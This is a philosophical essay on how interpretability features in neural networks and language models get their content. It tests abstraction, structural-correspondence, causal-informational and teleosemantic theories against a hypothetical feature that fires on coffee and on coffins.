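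Laurence and Margolis don't consider Berkeley's objection very serious, because a defender of abstraction can simply deny that ideas are images. They ask instead what the process of abstraction starts from. Suppose a learner begins with representations of the particular whitenesses of two snowballs and a sheet of paper. To group them together, she has to notice that each pair is alike, which gives her three likenesses. To see that these likenesses have something in common, she has to compare them too, which gives her three more, and so on without end. With four white things, the number of likenesses grows from 6 to 15 and then to 105. She could stop by noticing that all the things are alike in being white, but only if she could already represent whiteness.

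They conclude that abstraction can't be the source of every general representation, and that some are probably innate. They present this as the best explanation, not as a proof. Abstraction might still build broad representations out of narrow ones, such as "red" out of representations of particular shades. Neural networks seem to perform this more limited task.

### Abstraction in a convolutional network

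In *Empiricism without Magic*, Buckner (2018) argues that Locke was roughly right and that deep convolutional networks, which are widely used to classify images, contain the mechanism his account lacked. A chair looks very different from the front than from above. Engineers call such differences in position, size or angle nuisance variation. A network that recognises chairs must treat these views as similar while still distinguishing chairs from tables that share their angle or colour.

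A convolutional network processes an image by repeating three steps. In convolution, it slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixels under the filter by the weights and adds up the results, so the total is high where the image matches the filter's pattern. Rectification then replaces negative totals with zero. In max-pooling, the network divides the results into neighbourhoods and passes on only the largest value from each.

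A row of seven pixels, with 0 for dark and 1 for bright, is enough to show the effect. The filter has the weights −1 and 1, so it gives a positive total where dark changes to bright. The pooling step takes the largest of the first three totals and the largest of the last three.

| Step | Picture 1 | Picture 2 | Picture 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 0 1 1 1 1 1 0 | 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 |
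| Convolution | 1 0 0 0 0 −1 | 0 0 1 0 0 −1 | 0 0 0 0 0 −1 |
| Rectification | 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| Max-pooling | 1 0 | 1 0 | 0 0 |

Pictures 1 and 2 both contain a change from dark to bright, in different places, while picture 3 has none. Picture 1 differs from picture 3 in one pixel and from picture 2 in two, so as rows of pixels, pictures 1 and 3 are closer. After pooling, pictures 1 and 2 are identical and picture 3 is different, so the network has changed which pictures count as similar.

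One layer tolerates only small shifts. If the bright part of picture 2 began one pixel further to the right, pooling would give 0 1 instead of 1 0. A later layer that pooled these two values would give 1 in either case. Deep networks alternate the steps many times, combining edges into corners and corners into shapes, and they learn their filters from data.

Buckner describes the result using a space in which each image is a point and similar images lie close together. At first the regions for different categories are tangled, like several sheets of paper crumpled into one ball, and each layer helps unfold them. The general idea of a triangle is then a region of the transformed space. It covers both equilateral and scalene triangles without being a picture of either, which is a sensible reading of "all and none".

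This also lets Buckner define abstraction as a matter of degree. One format is more abstract than another, relative to a set of classification tasks, if it better tolerates the nuisance variation in those tasks. Buckner had good evidence that convolutional networks achieve this for everyday categories. When he wrote, several of them could label chairs with 50% to 70% accuracy in a standard collection of photographs, where chairs were the hardest of 20 categories. Information about an object's position and angle turned out to be most accessible in the deepest layers, so such networks do not simply discard these details. Related networks could generate new pictures of chairs from many viewpoints.

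Most language models have no pooling layers of this sort, but the definition still applies to their features. If the task is recognising coffee, for example, Ronge and colleagues' multilingual coffee latent is more abstract than the one that fires on "coff". But if the task is predicting the next few letters of a word, spelling matters and meaning is the nuisance. We have to choose a task before we can apply Buckner's measure to F, and choosing coffee recognition comes close to assuming the answer.

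The pooling example raises the same problem. For yes-or-no detectors, taking the largest value is equivalent to "or", because the result is 1 if at least one input is 1. Pooling detectors for an edge at two slightly different positions gives a useful general detector, whereas pooling a coffee detector with a coffin detector would give the disjunction that caused trouble in labelling F. The operation is the same in both cases, but the first result looks like a concept because its inputs already seem to belong together.

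### The respect in which things are alike

Edmund Husserl raised this objection to theories of abstraction in his *Logical Investigations*. A red triangle is like a red square in one way and like a green triangle in another, so every object belongs to many groups of similar things. To say which group we mean, we have to say in what respect its members are alike. But that respect, being red or being a triangle, is the concept that abstraction was meant to produce. If we try to define the respect by further similarities, we get similarities between similarities, and these never turn into a single kind that all the members share. Jerry Fodor later argued similarly that we can't explain what it means for two contents to be similar without already knowing what it means for them to be the same.

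The argument, applied to convolutional networks, is that each layer only groups patterns that resemble one another, and the next layer groups those groups. Adding more layers would therefore only produce something triangle-like, never the concept of a triangle. Some philosophers conclude that such a network would need a separate system of discrete symbols to have any concepts.

The regress is not very worrying for an account of how sorting works. A sieve separates gravel from sand by size without representing size, and a network's weights can likewise determine which similarities it uses to group images without the network representing those similarities. Laurence and Margolis discuss a comparable answer for people from W. V. Quine, who supposed that we are born with a sense of which qualities are alike.

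But the objection also concerns content, where it has more force. The stones left in a sieve share a minimum size, and they may share a minimum weight too. The holes make the sieve sort by size rather than weight, but they don't make its sorting correct or incorrect by either measure. Similarly, a region in a network's space of images includes whatever falls inside it, and if a stool lands in the region for chairs, likeness alone doesn't make that a mistake. Buckner claims only to explain how a system forms its own categories, and leaves aside concepts in the stricter sense, which come with objective standards of correctness. The networks that recognise chairs did have such a standard during training, but people supplied it when they labelled the photographs.

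### From likeness to structure

Modern defenders of resemblance look for it in relations, and no longer expect a state to look like what it represents. A feature's direction is a list of numbers, so it isn't brown or hot, but the relations among directions might match the relations among the things they represent. On a map of the London Underground, for example, the order of the dots along a line matches the order of the stations, even though the dots don't look like stations.

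This kind of match is called a structural correspondence. Let X be a set of vehicles with a relation R between them, such as "is close to", and let Y be a set of things with a relation S, such as "is similar in colour to". A mapping *m* that assigns a thing in Y to each vehicle in X preserves structure if, for every pair of vehicles,

R(x₁, x₂) if and only if S(m(x₁), m(x₂))

R and S can be different relations. Mathematicians call such a mapping an isomorphism if it also pairs the vehicles and the things one to one, with none left over. In *Formats of representation in large language models*, Mallory recommends a looser condition, homomorphism, which lets several vehicles stand for the same thing. That suits language models, where Ronge and colleagues found five latents in one layer with labels about coffee.

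The best-known example is place cells in the rat brain, each of which is most active when the animal is in a particular location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to be active together, so the pattern of which cells are active together matches the layout of the rat's surroundings. In several models of route planning, the rat's brain uses this pattern to find the shortest way to a goal.

Researchers have found similar matches in language models. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) describes a study in which Abdou and colleagues compared the activity that colour words produce in three language models with a standard chart of how similar colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activity. The match was modest but statistically significant, even though the models had learned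 from text alone. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in other models along which events are ordered roughly by date.

Structural resemblance accounts for error better than plain likeness does. If F represents coffee because of its place among other features, it still represents coffee when it fires on a coffin, so the firing is a mistake.

Structural correspondence is nevertheless almost as easy to find as resemblance. Any set of vehicles can be paired off, in any way we like, with any set of things of the same size. If we then define R to hold between two vehicles exactly when S holds between the things they are paired with, the formula above is true. We could do this with features and drinks, or with features and the moons of Jupiter. Restricting R to relations that someone can measure in the network helps, but leaves many accidental matches. Like most defenders of the theory, Williams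 therefore holds that a correspondence gives a state its content only if the system uses it and that use helps to explain why the system succeeds.

### Whether language models use the correspondence

On Williams's account, a system uses a resemblance only if it meets two conditions. First, the system's processing must respond to the relation between the vehicles. Slight differences in the colour of neurons might match some pattern in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences, so they fail this condition. Second, the match must matter to how well the system does its job. If distances in a frog's patterns of brain activity happened to mirror the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, this would explain nothing about how the frog catches flies, even if the frog's brain were sensitive to the distances in its own activity.

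There is some evidence that language models respond to relations between their internal states. Merullo and colleagues studied models that complete a list of capital cities, and found that a step inside the model adds a particular vector (a list of numbers) to the vector for "Poland", which leads to the answer "Warsaw". When they added the same vector to the one for "China", the model moved towards "Beijing". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and often it made the right city more likely without changing the answer. Mallory points to a more general mechanism in transformers, the design behind most language models. Their attention heads multiply pairs of vectors together to measure how well the two match, which makes relations between vectors available to the rest of the computation.

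It is harder to show that the model succeeds because of a match with the world. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined a clever octopus that taps an undersea telegraph cable between two islands. It learns the patterns in the messages well enough to impersonate one of the correspondents, but it has never come across a coconut, and they argue that it has no way of knowing what "coconut" means. A language model trained only on text seems to be in the same position. Structural correspondence is still possible, because relations between the model's states can match relations between things it has never encountered. However, the colour words in Abdou's study might be arranged by how people use them in sentences, and match the colours only because our use of the words does.

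These two possibilities are hard to separate because both lead to the same behaviour most of the time. Williams supposes that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that few people notice. A model that still answers "Warsaw" would be wrong about Poland but right about what people are likely to write. He argues that whether this answer counts as a success depends on how the model was trained. Training on next-word prediction rewards probable text, while later training on human ratings can reward true answers. Even a model trained only to predict text might track the real capitals as a step towards its predictions, so the training task alone doesn't show whether the model tracks capitals or what people write about them.

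He proposes an experiment in which researchers would adjust the arrangement of a model's internal states to fit either the facts or the statistics of words, and see which adjustment improves the model's performance more. They would need cases where the facts and the statistics differ. For example, people may well mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital.

Chen and colleagues have done part of this. They pushed two models' internal states away from a city's correct latitude and longitude, and the models became much worse at naming the country it is in. But they didn't test the rival arrangement based on words. They also scored the answers for truth, although both models had only learned to predict text. Williams concludes that language models could in principle represent the world through structural correspondence, but that nobody has yet shown they do.

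### Features in a network of meanings

If a feature's place in a structure determines its content, then no feature has content independently of the others. This is a form of holism, the view that an expression's meaning depends on its relations to other expressions. Grindrod (2026, *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*) and others have argued that the design of language models suggests holism, because the models represent words as points in a space where words with similar meanings lie close together. The individual dimensions of the space have no particular meaning. Two models can have quite different spaces and still capture a word's meaning in the same way if the word has the same nearest neighbours in both.

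The discovery of interpretable latents seems to count against this view. If an autoencoder can rebuild the activity for "king" from latents for royalty, leadership and being male, perhaps the word gets its meaning from these parts rather than from its neighbours.

Grindrod replies that being able to rebuild something from parts doesn't show that the parts are meaningful. If we printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten strips, many strips would be identical. We could use them to rebuild many words, but we would learn nothing from them about what the words mean. Unlike the strips, latents can often be interpreted, so he also looks at what they respond to.

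In one example from *Moby-Dick*, four latents account for nearly all the activity on the word "growing". One responds to forms of "grow", another to words ending in "-ing", a third to words that predict "me" or "myself", and a fourth to verbs involving the body. The first carries most of the meaning, so it is hard to see the word as built from simpler ideas. A random sample of 25 latents from Gemma 2 2B included ones for air conditioning, aviation regulations and video compression, which are too specific to be basic ingredients of other meanings. Larger autoencoders tend to have even narrower latents, and the absorption that Chanin and colleagues found can leave odd gaps in general ones. An autoencoder design intended to produce more general latents did not produce obvious building blocks either.

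Grindrod's case against treating latents as atoms of meaning is reasonable, although much of it relies on automatically generated labels, which can be badly wrong. Grindrod instead puts latents on the same level as words, as further points in a single network organized by similarity of meaning. *Scaling Monosemanticity* offers some support for this view, since it found that latents with related labels lie close together.

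Grindrod's proposal requires the features to be countable. In a continuous space there is another direction between any two, so a network with a point for every direction would have infinitely many points. He doubts that every direction is a meaningful feature, because we don't expect one halfway between salt and air conditioning. He may be right, but his argument relies on human judgement about which meanings are possible, and that judgement may not hold for a model.

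Holism also makes the instability of autoencoders more serious. If a latent's content depends on its neighbours, and the neighbours change with the seed, its content could change too, even when the latent reappears. Using the model's own words as neighbours would avoid some of this problem, since the model's vocabulary doesn't depend on the seed.

### What the rule needs to know about F

To apply the structural rule to F, a researcher would first look at the features closest to it. If these respond to tea, cocoa and breakfast, F sits where we would expect a feature for coffee or hot drinks. If they respond to "scoff", "coffer" and "cough", it sits among features for spelling. The researcher would then need evidence that later layers respond to this closeness, and that the model does better when the arrangement of features more accurately matches how drinks relate to each other.

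The breadth of a concept might show up in the same way. A feature for hot drinks in general should be about equally close to the features for tea, coffee and cocoa, while a feature for coffee should be closer to the feature for espresso than to the one for tea. This would be useful evidence, though distances vary by degree, so the line between the two patterns may not be sharp.

More than one mapping from features to concepts can preserve all the distances. Suppose there are only three features, F, G and H, where F and G are 1 unit apart and each is 3 units from H. Suppose also that, on some scale of similarity between drinks, coffee and tea differ by 1 and each differs from water by 3. If we match H with water, we can match F with coffee and G with tea, or F with tea and G with coffee, and preserve all the distances either way. A further feature for espresso could decide between them, but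 only if we know that it is about espresso, and the rule determines that content from its neighbours too. The more features we include, the fewer mappings will fit, but we have to settle the contents of all the features together.

F's firing record includes none of these relations, because it connects one feature with 10,000 passages and the rule compares features with one another. The only distance F has by itself is its distance from itself, which is zero for everything, so we can map F to coffee, coffins or Neptune without breaking the rule. Recording how strongly F fires would add an order from weak to strong, but that order could match the model's confidence that coffee is present or how closely a word's spelling resembles "coffee". Two features could also fire on the same 300 passages but point in different directions and have different neighbours, so the structural rule could give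 them different contents.

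## Deciding by cause and information

F's firing record contains none of the relations that the structural rule needs, but it shows which passages cause F to fire. Causal theories of content start from such facts. Dennis Stampe revived interest in these theories in 1977, partly with the earlier case of identical twins. A photograph of one twin, Judy, looks as much like her sister Trudy, and a bad photograph might not look much like either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the photograph is of Judy because Judy, and not Trudy, played the right part in causing it.

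Unlike a photograph, which has one sitter, F has fired on 300 passages. The simplest way to extend the idea is the crude causal theory, on which a state represents whatever causes it. F would then represent coffee or tea or coffins or the subject of any of the remaining 20 passages, so none of its firings could be a mistake.

The crude theory also wrongly counts some causes as part of a state's content. A drug or an electrode can trigger the brain state that normally goes with seeing a dog, but the state doesn't mean "dog or electrode". Researchers can do much the same to a language model by setting a feature's activation by hand.

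Later theories try to separate the causes that fix content from the rest, without mentioning meanings or intentions, since those are what the theories are supposed to explain. Stampe suggested counting only the causes that operate under normal conditions. Twelve rings in a tree stump mean twelve years of growth if the weather was normal, though a very bad year might leave no ring. Similarly, a fox that someone took for a dog in fog would not count. But if only dogs in good light count, the content might be "dog in good light", and we would need a reason to think the state still means "dog" in the dark.

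We would also have to define normal text for F. Web pages and funeral magazines are both normal. If we called passages about coffins abnormal because F activates on them by mistake, we would already be assuming that F represents coffee.

### Information and the learning period

In 1981, Fred Dretske based content on information, which he defined using probabilities. Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, state his rule as follows. Given certain background conditions, a state R carries the information that S is the case if and only if

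P(S | R) = 1 and P(S) < 1

The second part excludes anything that the background conditions already make certain. The table applies the rule to F's firings in the original sample.

| What the passage is | Probability given that F fires | Probability for any passage | Does F carry this information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About coffee | 0.60 | 0.02 | No |
| About a hot drink | 0.90 | 0.05 | No |
| About a hot drink or coffins | 0.93 | 0.052 | No |
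| Text of any kind | 1 | 1 | No |
| One of the 300 passages on which F fires | 1 | 0.03 | Yes |

F doesn't carry the information that a passage is about coffee, because 120 of its 300 firings are on passages about other topics. Only a label that covers every firing can pass this test, and under such a label F never fires wrongly. Artiga and Sebastián add that hardly anything in nature makes something else certain, so few brain states would carry information about the things we take them to represent.

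Dretske tried to allow for error by adding a learning period. A teacher shows the learner real dogs in good light, and keeps foxes and stuffed dogs away, until an internal state comes to respond to dogs. The state's content is then fixed, so if a fox triggers it later, the learner has made a mistake.

Fodor objected that learning has no clear end, since children use a word both rightly and wrongly for a long time before their use becomes consistent. This is less of a problem for a language model because its training stops at a definite step, although its makers may train it further. His other objection is harder to answer. If the learner had met a fox just before the end of the learning period, the fox would have set off the state then too. So perhaps the learner acquired a state that means "dog or fox", and responding to a fox the following day was no mistake. We could reply that the teacher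 meant to teach "dog", but that relies on the teacher's intention.

F never had a learning period of the kind Dretske describes, in which the model was shown coffee but not coffins. Its training text presumably mentioned both from the start, so F's firing may never have been a certain sign of coffee. Buckner argues in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content* that theories that explain content by an agent's past face a persistent tension between giving a state a definite content and allowing it to be wrong.

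### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own proposal, which he published in 1987 and later refined, starts from the idea that mistakes depend on correct uses, and not the other way round. Foxes set off the dog state only because dogs do. If dogs stopped setting it off, foxes would stop too, but if people got better at recognising foxes, dogs would go on setting it off. On this theory, a state means K if it meets three conditions:

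1. It is a law that Ks cause the state.
2. Anything else that causes the state does so only because Ks do, while Ks don't depend on it in return.
3. This dependence holds at a single time and is not just a matter of which link came first.

The third condition deals with cases like that of Pavlov's dogs. A dog that hears a bell before its meals starts to salivate at the bell because it already salivated at food, but its saliva doesn't mean "food".

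We can't determine from F's firing record whether F meets these conditions, because the record shows which passages activate F but not which of these links would survive without the others. To find out, we would have to break one link and observe what happens to the rest. The table compares two possibilities.

| Change | If the coffin firings depend on the coffee firings | If both depend on the letters "coff" |
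|---|---|---|
| Coffee no longer sets off F | Coffin firings stop | Coffin firings can continue |
| Coffins no longer set off F | Coffee firings continue | Coffee firings can continue |
| The letters "coff" no longer set off F | Coffee in other spellings can still set off F | Both stop |

In the first case, F means "coffee" and its firings on "coffin" are errors. In the second, F means the letters "coff". It fires on English passages about coffee only because they contain those letters, and it would still fire on the letters if writers started spelling the drink differently. The second answer seems right for the latent that Ronge and colleagues found firing on "coff".

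The same reasoning counts against features that seem to represent the drink. Coffee can reach a language model only through strings of text. If only one string connected coffee to F, F's content would always be the string. If several did, such as "coffee", "Kaffee" and the Japanese word, F could stop responding to any one of them and still respond to coffee through the others. If writers everywhere renamed the drink, F could also stop responding to coffee and still respond to the old strings. There is then no single response that all the others depend on, so on Fodor's theory F has no content. This appears to be true of Ronge and colleagues' multilingual coffee latent.

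Adams and Aizawa pointed out that the right electrode could trigger almost any brain state, including one that is supposed to represent dogs, whether or not dogs could trigger it. Nearly every state would then fail the second condition, because it would have a cause that doesn't depend on the correct one. Researchers routinely run this kind of experiment on features, since they can raise F's activation directly even if coffee has no effect on it.

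Indistinguishable things are also a problem. People once used "jade" for two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that nobody could tell apart. If either mineral stopped setting off someone's jade state, the other would stop too. Because each link depends on the other, the state can't mean either mineral. It can't mean "jade" either, because breaking the link with one of the minerals would also break the link with jade. Two drinks that writers described in identical words would cause the same problem for F.

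Critics also ask why there should be any such dependence between causes. Saying that the state means "dog" and people confuse foxes with dogs is circular, because the dependence was supposed to explain the meaning. In a neural network, training could explain the dependence without mentioning meaning. For example, training on texts about coffee might have made F sensitive to "coff", and coffins would never have activated it otherwise. That dependence would be real, but Fodor's third condition rules it out because it lies in F's history.

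### The most effective cause

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, proposed that a mental term for a natural kind refers to the kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. The theory needs only the rate at which members of each kind set off the term. Suppose someone meets six members of one kind, and four of them set off a certain state. All three members of a second kind set it off, and so does one of the four members of a third. The state refers to the second kind, which has the highest rate, even though the first has set it off more times.

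Coffee sets off F 90% of the time, coffins 50%, and tea and other hot drinks 30%. If these all count as natural kinds, F refers to coffee. It also refers to coffee in the imagined sample from a funeral magazine, because each topic sets off F at the same rate as before. About 97% of F's firings in that sample would then be mistakes. The theory therefore allows for many errors and, unlike precision, gives the same answer for both samples.

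Rates from actual encounters can mislead in other ways. If the sample contained only one passage about chicory and F fired on it, chicory's rate would be 100%, higher than coffee's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another problem. A child who has seldom seen a real pig may think of one whenever an adult asks which animal goes "oink, oink". The question would then be a more efficient cause of the thought than pigs are, so by this measure the child's pig concept would refer to the question. This makes the measure hard to apply to language models, which receive both questions about coffee and descriptions of coffee as text.

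Marius Usher's theory, in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content* (2001), isn't limited to natural kinds. A concept represents the class of things most likely to have caused it, whatever caused it on a given occasion. His measure of this comes from information theory. For F, it is the logarithm of a ratio, and since the logarithm doesn't change the ranking, we can use the ratio itself:

P(F fires | class) / P(F fires)

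F fires on 3% of all passages, so we divide each class's firing rate by 0.03.

| Class | Firing rate | Ratio | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 0.90 | 30 | 0.72 |
| Coffee or coffins | 0.864 | 28.8 | 0.731 |
| Hot drinks | 0.54 | 18 | 0.675 |

"Coffee" now scores higher than "coffee or coffins", reversing their order by F1. When we join two separate classes, the firing rate of the result is a weighted average of their rates, so it can't be higher than the better of the two. Covering more of the firings raises a label's F1 but doesn't in itself raise the ratio, so a disjunction can never score higher than the better of its two parts.

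The same arithmetic means that the rule tends to select contents that are too narrow. Suppose this time that F fires on every passage about espresso. Espresso then has a ratio of 1/0.03, or 33.3, which is higher than coffee's. Whenever F's firing rate varies within a class, some part of the class has a higher rate than the whole. We could keep dividing the class until we reached a single passage on which F fired, and that passage would also have a ratio of 33.3, the highest possible. To stop at coffee, we would need to know in advance which classes are allowed.

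The result also depends on which measure of information we use. The ratio covers only the cases where F fires and the class is present, while the usual definition of mutual information averages over every outcome, including those where F doesn't fire. We have already calculated that average in another form, as the number of bits a label saves when we describe where F fires. Over the 10,000 passages, "coffee" saves 916 bits, "coffee or coffins" 948 and "hot drinks" 1,154. So F carries more information about coffee than about hot drinks by the ratio, but less by mutual information.

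### Comparing states as well as causes

In Usher's theory, the class must be the best predictor of the state, and, as a second condition, the state must predict the class better than any other state does. Suppose one brain state responds to dogs and another to mammals in general. A dog might set off both every time, but the first is better evidence that a dog is present, so only the first can represent dogs. Usher (2004), in *Comment on Ryder’s SINBAD Neurosemantics*, argues that this approach makes error an ordinary result of noisy processing rather than a malfunction. The approach can even account for an animal whose danger signal is usually a false alarm.

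Whether F meets the second condition depends on the network's other features. Suppose the network also has a feature, G, that fires on all 30 passages about espresso and on nothing else. A passage is certainly about coffee when G fires, but the probability is only 0.60 when F fires, so F can't represent coffee. G doesn't represent coffee either, because it fires on 100% of the espresso passages but only 15% of the coffee passages. If the network had only these two features, nothing in it would represent coffee.

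Artiga and Sebastián raise a related objection about redundancy. A person's visual and auditory systems might both represent the path of the same moving object, but the second condition allows only the one that is better evidence for the path to do so, unless they are equally good evidence. Similarly, of the five coffee latents that Ronge and colleagues found in a single layer, only the one that is the best evidence for coffee could represent it, unless some were tied for best.

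Artiga and Sebastián also describe errors that the theory can't accommodate. The dronefly is a harmless insect that predators avoid because it looks like a honeybee. Suppose a predator's bee state fires for 60% of both insects, and droneflies outnumber bees by three to two. The state is then wrong more often than right, and bees no longer meet the first condition better than droneflies do. If bees evolved to look a little less like typical bees, droneflies would meet it better, and the state would represent droneflies. But then we couldn't explain why the predator avoids a harmless insect.

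They also object that the content could change if we killed some bees. This seems too strong as a criticism of the first condition, which compares the firing rates for each kind of insect, because those rates don't depend on how many bees there are. But the dronefly case does show that the best cause of a state can differ from the thing that makes sense of the animal's behaviour.

A more general difficulty is that nearby causes almost always predict a state better than distant ones. Researchers usually take one area of the brain to represent faces, but its activity probably depends even more closely on an earlier stage of vision. If F is a latent, the activity in its layer determines whether it fires. The patterns of activity that make F fire therefore have a ratio of 33.3, and one of them is certain to be present whenever it fires. On Dretske's definition, F carries information about its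 own layer, and on Usher's theory, the layer's activity is an ideal candidate for what F represents.

Chris Eliasmith, who defends a similar theory, holds that a state cannot represent anything that the system's internal computations connect to it. This would exclude the layer's activity but not the letters in the passage. Artiga and Sebastián reply that it also excludes too much, because some brain states do represent other states of the brain or body.

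Finally, Rupert allows a state to have a disjunctive extension if two kinds have roughly equal success rates and all the others are far behind. F doesn't qualify, since its rates of 90% and 50% are not close. But if F also fired on 90% of passages about coffins, it would represent "coffee or coffins", and firing on coffins would never be an error. Artiga and Sebastián object that equal rates can't distinguish a state with two meanings from one that regularly makes the same mistake.

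### Why kinds are especially difficult

In each of these theories, a state gets its content from what sets it off. But only particular passages set off F, and they do so because of some of their properties. Coffee as a kind never acts on the network separately from its instances.

*On thinking of kinds* (Ryder, 2006) uses a test that helps with general properties. Suppose a patch of a certain shade of red makes a brain cell fire. If the cell would also have fired for another shade of red, but not for blue, then it responded to the redness and not to the exact shade. This explains how a state can respond to something general although each of its causes is particular. A kind, however, has many properties. Coffee is dark, bitter and full of caffeine, and people drink it at breakfast, but any one passage mentions only a few of these things. If we apply the test to F, we find the set of signs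 of coffee that make it fire, which is different from coffee itself.

Ryder thinks that existing theories mostly fail because of this gap. In one philosophical example, a liquid looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical structure, XYZ. The word "water" doesn't apply to XYZ, yet XYZ would set off our water state just as reliably. Theories based on how well a state tracks things also tend to add the viewing conditions to the content. A state for gold tracks gold in good light better than gold in general, so these theories imply that its content is "gold in good light". The drift from coffee to espresso is similar, and F might do even better on passages that name the drink clearly in the first line. Ryder argues that we can't simply dismiss such contents as unnatural, because a theory of content should help explain why we find some categories natural, so it can't take their naturalness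 for granted.

Ryder's proposal starts from the idea that the members of a kind share many properties, and that something explains why those properties go together. The properties of water go together because of its molecular structure, those of a species because of common ancestry, and those of screwdrivers because of the job people make them to do. Ryder calls whatever explains such a cluster a source of correlation, and suggests that brain cells can learn to respond to these sources.

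The suggested mechanism is called SINBAD, for "Set of INteracting BAckpropagating Dendrites". A cell in the cortex receives signals through several large branches called dendrites. On this theory, each dendrite adjusts its connections until it contributes as much to the cell's output as the others do. Suppose one dendrite has an input from a detector of green balls and another has one from a detector of whistles. If a ball and a whistle happen to appear together, each dendrite might contribute 40 units. When a ball later appears without a whistle, one dendrite contributes 40 and the other nothing. No adjustment will make these two inputs match for long. But if the dendrites also receive signals about beaks and feathers, their contributions can match by depending on those signals, because birds have both. The cell ends up responding to birds, the kind that explains why its inputs match.

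This gives Ryder a way to identify errors. A dog that looks like a cat from one angle might set off a cell that is coming to respond to cats. If three dendrites agree and two don't, the resulting adjustment makes the cell slightly worse at matching its inputs until exposure to more cats corrects it. The dog made the cell fire, but it doesn't explain how the cell's inputs came to agree, so it isn't part of the content. If cats and dogs both explained the agreement, the cell would be equivocal between them.

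Language models don't learn by this mechanism, but we can apply the idea behind it to F. Passages about coffee tend to contain words such as "barista", "beans", "mug" and "caffeine", which occur together because of the drink. If F uses many such signs, it tracks a cluster that coffee explains. A passage about a coffin gives F only the letters "coff", so firing there is then an error, even if it happens half the time. If F uses only the letters, it doesn't track the cluster, and this argument gives no reason to call the coffin firings errors.

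The concept's level of generality is harder to settle. Espresso and hot drinks are also sources of correlation, so we would have to show that coffee explains the agreement among F's inputs better than they do. The words might also appear together because of writers' habits, in which case F could be tracking a way of writing rather than the drink.

Ryder's full theory adds that evolution designed the cortex to find sources of correlation. Usher, responding to an earlier presentation, argues that this addition doesn't help explain what a cell represents. A cell that represents one kind could have come to respond to another and been just as useful for prediction, so its usefulness can't be what makes it represent the first. He mentions neurons in monkeys that responded to cats until researchers changed the task, and afterwards responded to animals with long legs. Usher thinks they now represent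 long-legged animals, whereas a theory based on history would probably imply that they still represent cats. Developers who retrain a language model could face the same choice over a feature whose responses change.

### Misrepresentation as a barrier for interpretability

*Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, an online dialogue, applies these problems to interpretability. Researchers often look for a direction that is active if and only if a concept such as "horse" is present. But if the network sometimes mistakes a cow at night for a horse, its real horse direction will also be active for some cows. A researcher who expects a perfect match may then reject the direction or call it polysemantic, even though it has a single meaning and the network has misclassified the cow. The dialogue concludes that correlations in a trained network don't address misrepresentation at all.

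That conclusion is too strong. The argument works against a search for perfect matches, and so against Dretske's original definition, but Rupert and Usher both use correlations and still allow a state to be wrong. Sober, Shapiro and Roche, in *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning*, point out that misrepresentation is possible if content requires only a positive correlation. F's firing is positively correlated with coffee, so on that view F can represent coffee and still fire wrongly on a coffin.

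However, positive correlations are very easy to find, and F also correlates positively with hot drinks and coffins. Sober and colleagues therefore consider how to choose between a simple content and a disjunction. They use, among other tools, the Akaike Information Criterion, which penalises a model for each number that has to be adjusted to fit the data. If we treat each label as a simple model of when F fires, the criterion still favours "coffee or coffins" over "coffee", because adding coffins to the label saves 32 bits, while the penalty for one more adjustable number is about 1.4 bits.

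Readers of the dialogue suggested other ways to identify mistakes, such as checking the predictions that follow from a state. If someone sees a cow at night and confidently expects a torch to reveal a horse, the expectation is wrong. If they think brown fur and black-and-white patches are equally likely, "horse or cow at night" may accurately describe their state. By the same standard, F's firing on a funeral passage would be an error if it made the model predict "barista". Firing that raised the probability of both "espresso" and "undertaker" would instead support the disjunction.

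Another reader warned that the network may not be making the mistake. A latent for cats that also fires on raccoons might be the autoencoder's poor copy of a cat detector that doesn't respond to raccoons. Or the detector might respond to raccoons too, and later layers might correct the error. In that case the latent's label would need an exception, but the model as a whole wouldn't confuse the two animals.

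A third reply was that the question hardly matters, because safety researchers want to know what a feature does, and there may be no single right account of what it means. This is reasonable as long as researchers have already observed what the feature does, but a deception monitor has to work in situations nobody has observed.

The dialogue suggests asking what training optimised a direction to detect. Poldrack (2020), in *The physics of representation*, applies this approach to a well-known error in image classifiers. Researchers can make a network classify a picture of a panda as a gibbon by changing the picture too slightly for people to notice. We might wonder whether the network's "gibbon" state means "gibbon" or "gibbon, or picture altered in this way". Poldrack replies that the network was trained to minimise errors in classifying objects, so by that standard "gibbon" is clearly an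 error. His reply works best for the classifier's output, because people supplied the correct category for every training picture. Nobody supplied a correct answer for F, and the objective of predicting text isn't defined in terms of coffee.

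## Deciding by what training selected

Poldrack's reply about the panda belongs to teleosemantics, a family of theories on which a state's content depends on what it has the function of indicating or guiding. A thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood, so only the pumping is a function. A heart that stops pumping still has that function but is failing to perform it. Teleosemantics explains misrepresentation in the same way. If F has the function of indicating coffee, it still has that function when it fires on a passage about a coffin, so the firing is an error.

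Like Usher's theory, teleosemantics allows a signal to represent danger even if it is usually a false alarm. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) point out in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that a false alarm harms a prey animal much less than a missed predator does. The rare correct alarms can therefore explain why the animals have the signal. Functions also extend to new cases, which helps with one half of the generality problem. The heart of an animal born tomorrow will have the function of pumping blood, and a state with the function of indicating coffee will be correct when it indicates coffee that no text has mentioned yet.

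### The frog and the pellet

The other half, which kind of thing a state is about, is harder. Philosophers usually discuss it with the example of a frog, which shoots out its tongue when something small and dark moves across its field of view. In the wild this is usually a fly, but in a laboratory the frog will also snap at a lead pellet. The visual state that sets off the snap could mean "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". The frog misrepresents the pellet on the first two readings but represents it correctly on the third, even though the pellet isn't food.

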